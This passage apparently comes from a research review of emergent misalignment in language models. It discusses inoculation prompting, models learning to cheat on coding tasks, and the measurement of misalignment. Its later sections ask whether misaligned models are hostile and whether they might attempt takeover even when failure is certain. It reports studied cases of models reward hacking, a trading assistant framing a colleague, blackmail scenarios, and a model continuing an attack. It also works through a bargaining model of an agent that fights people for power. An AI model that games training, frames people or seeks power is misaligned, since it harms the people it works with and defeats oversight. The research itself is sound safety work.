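Inoculation had no clear benefit in this study, and some of the highest rates came from runs where the model had permission to cheat. But the researchers compared the prompts on only one small model, which had little misalignment to remove. They also used a KL penalty, which later runs suggested might reduce misalignment by itself. Jose and Stastny's repeated runs, which support inoculation, are stronger evidence than this study.

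Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differed from Anthropic's. Open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does, or may have a weaker concept of themselves as the one cheating. A model could also memorise the three available hacks without learning anything more general. But more varied tasks do not guarantee wider misalignment. Other researchers trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat on a wide range of coding tasks, and both cheated often but showed almost none. Both did become misaligned after fine-tuning on bad examples.

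Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judging methods sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from small models as misalignment, so they used a stricter judge. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again.

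In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour across eight open models and 13 sets of training examples. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often misbehaved in very different ways. The overall rate alone therefore can't show whether a model has become hostile, dishonest or just worse at answering questions.

### Whether the models are hostile

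The trading assistant gets a larger role by framing a colleague, so its behaviour could be simple conflict. It would be hostility only if the assistant wanted power over people for its own sake, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Harmful answers in conversation are better evidence of hostility because the model gains nothing from them. Giving dangerous medical advice, for example, doesn't bring it resources or prevent it from being shut down. But the model might only be writing what a malicious character would write, without any lasting aim. Researchers could check by giving the model a task it normally tries hard to finish and seeing whether it would accept a lower score in order to hurt someone, but none of these experiments did that.

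The difference hardly matters to someone who follows the advice. It matters more for predicting what a model will do over a long period, because a lasting aim would persist when the subject or prompt changed, and much of the misalignment in these experiments does not.

### Attempts at power with no chance of success

A hostile model might try to seize power even when it was certain to fail. In the bargaining example, fighting was worth 100p − 20 to the agent and sharing was worth 60, so it fought only if its chance of winning, p, was above 0.8. Now suppose the agent also gets b points from fighting people, whatever the result. It then fights if p is above 0.8 − b/100. With b at 30, it fights if its chance of winning is above 50%. With b above 80, it fights even if it is certain to lose, and with b above 120, it does so even if people offer it everything they have.

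That agent still compares its options, but a model that imitates a character may not. Human stories contain many villains who pursue hopeless plans. If training has made a model more likely to imitate such a character, it might take the next step in a takeover because the character would, even if the plan is hopeless.

Learned hostility differs from the usual account of why AI might seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic case relies heavily on assuming that AI systems could take over very easily, and that without this assumption, the trade-offs they face matter much more. Those trade-offs restrain a system only if it takes them into account. Better defences would make a villainous character less likely to succeed, but might not stop it from trying.

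There is some evidence that models act without a clear idea of how they will benefit. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no such idea, though they showed no sign of hostility. But the experiments on emergent misalignment give little direct evidence that models will try to gain power when they have no hope of succeeding. The blackmail and trading scenarios offered the model an obvious way to succeed, and the researchers did not vary its chances of success.

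An attempt to seize power would also take many steps. If a model acted in character 20% of the time, independently at each step, it would complete ten steps about once in ten million attempts. But the steps may not be independent. Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to continue an attack once it had taken a few steps, and a model that has started to play a villain might likewise keep playing one.

An attempt that can't succeed could still injure people or destroy data. It would also warn people that something was wrong, whereas an agent that calculated its chances would wait until it could win. Researchers could tell which kind of model they have by repeating the trading scenario with different odds of success, for example by telling the model that lawyers check every accusation. A model that frames the colleague to gain a larger role should then do it less often, while one that is acting out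 a character might not.
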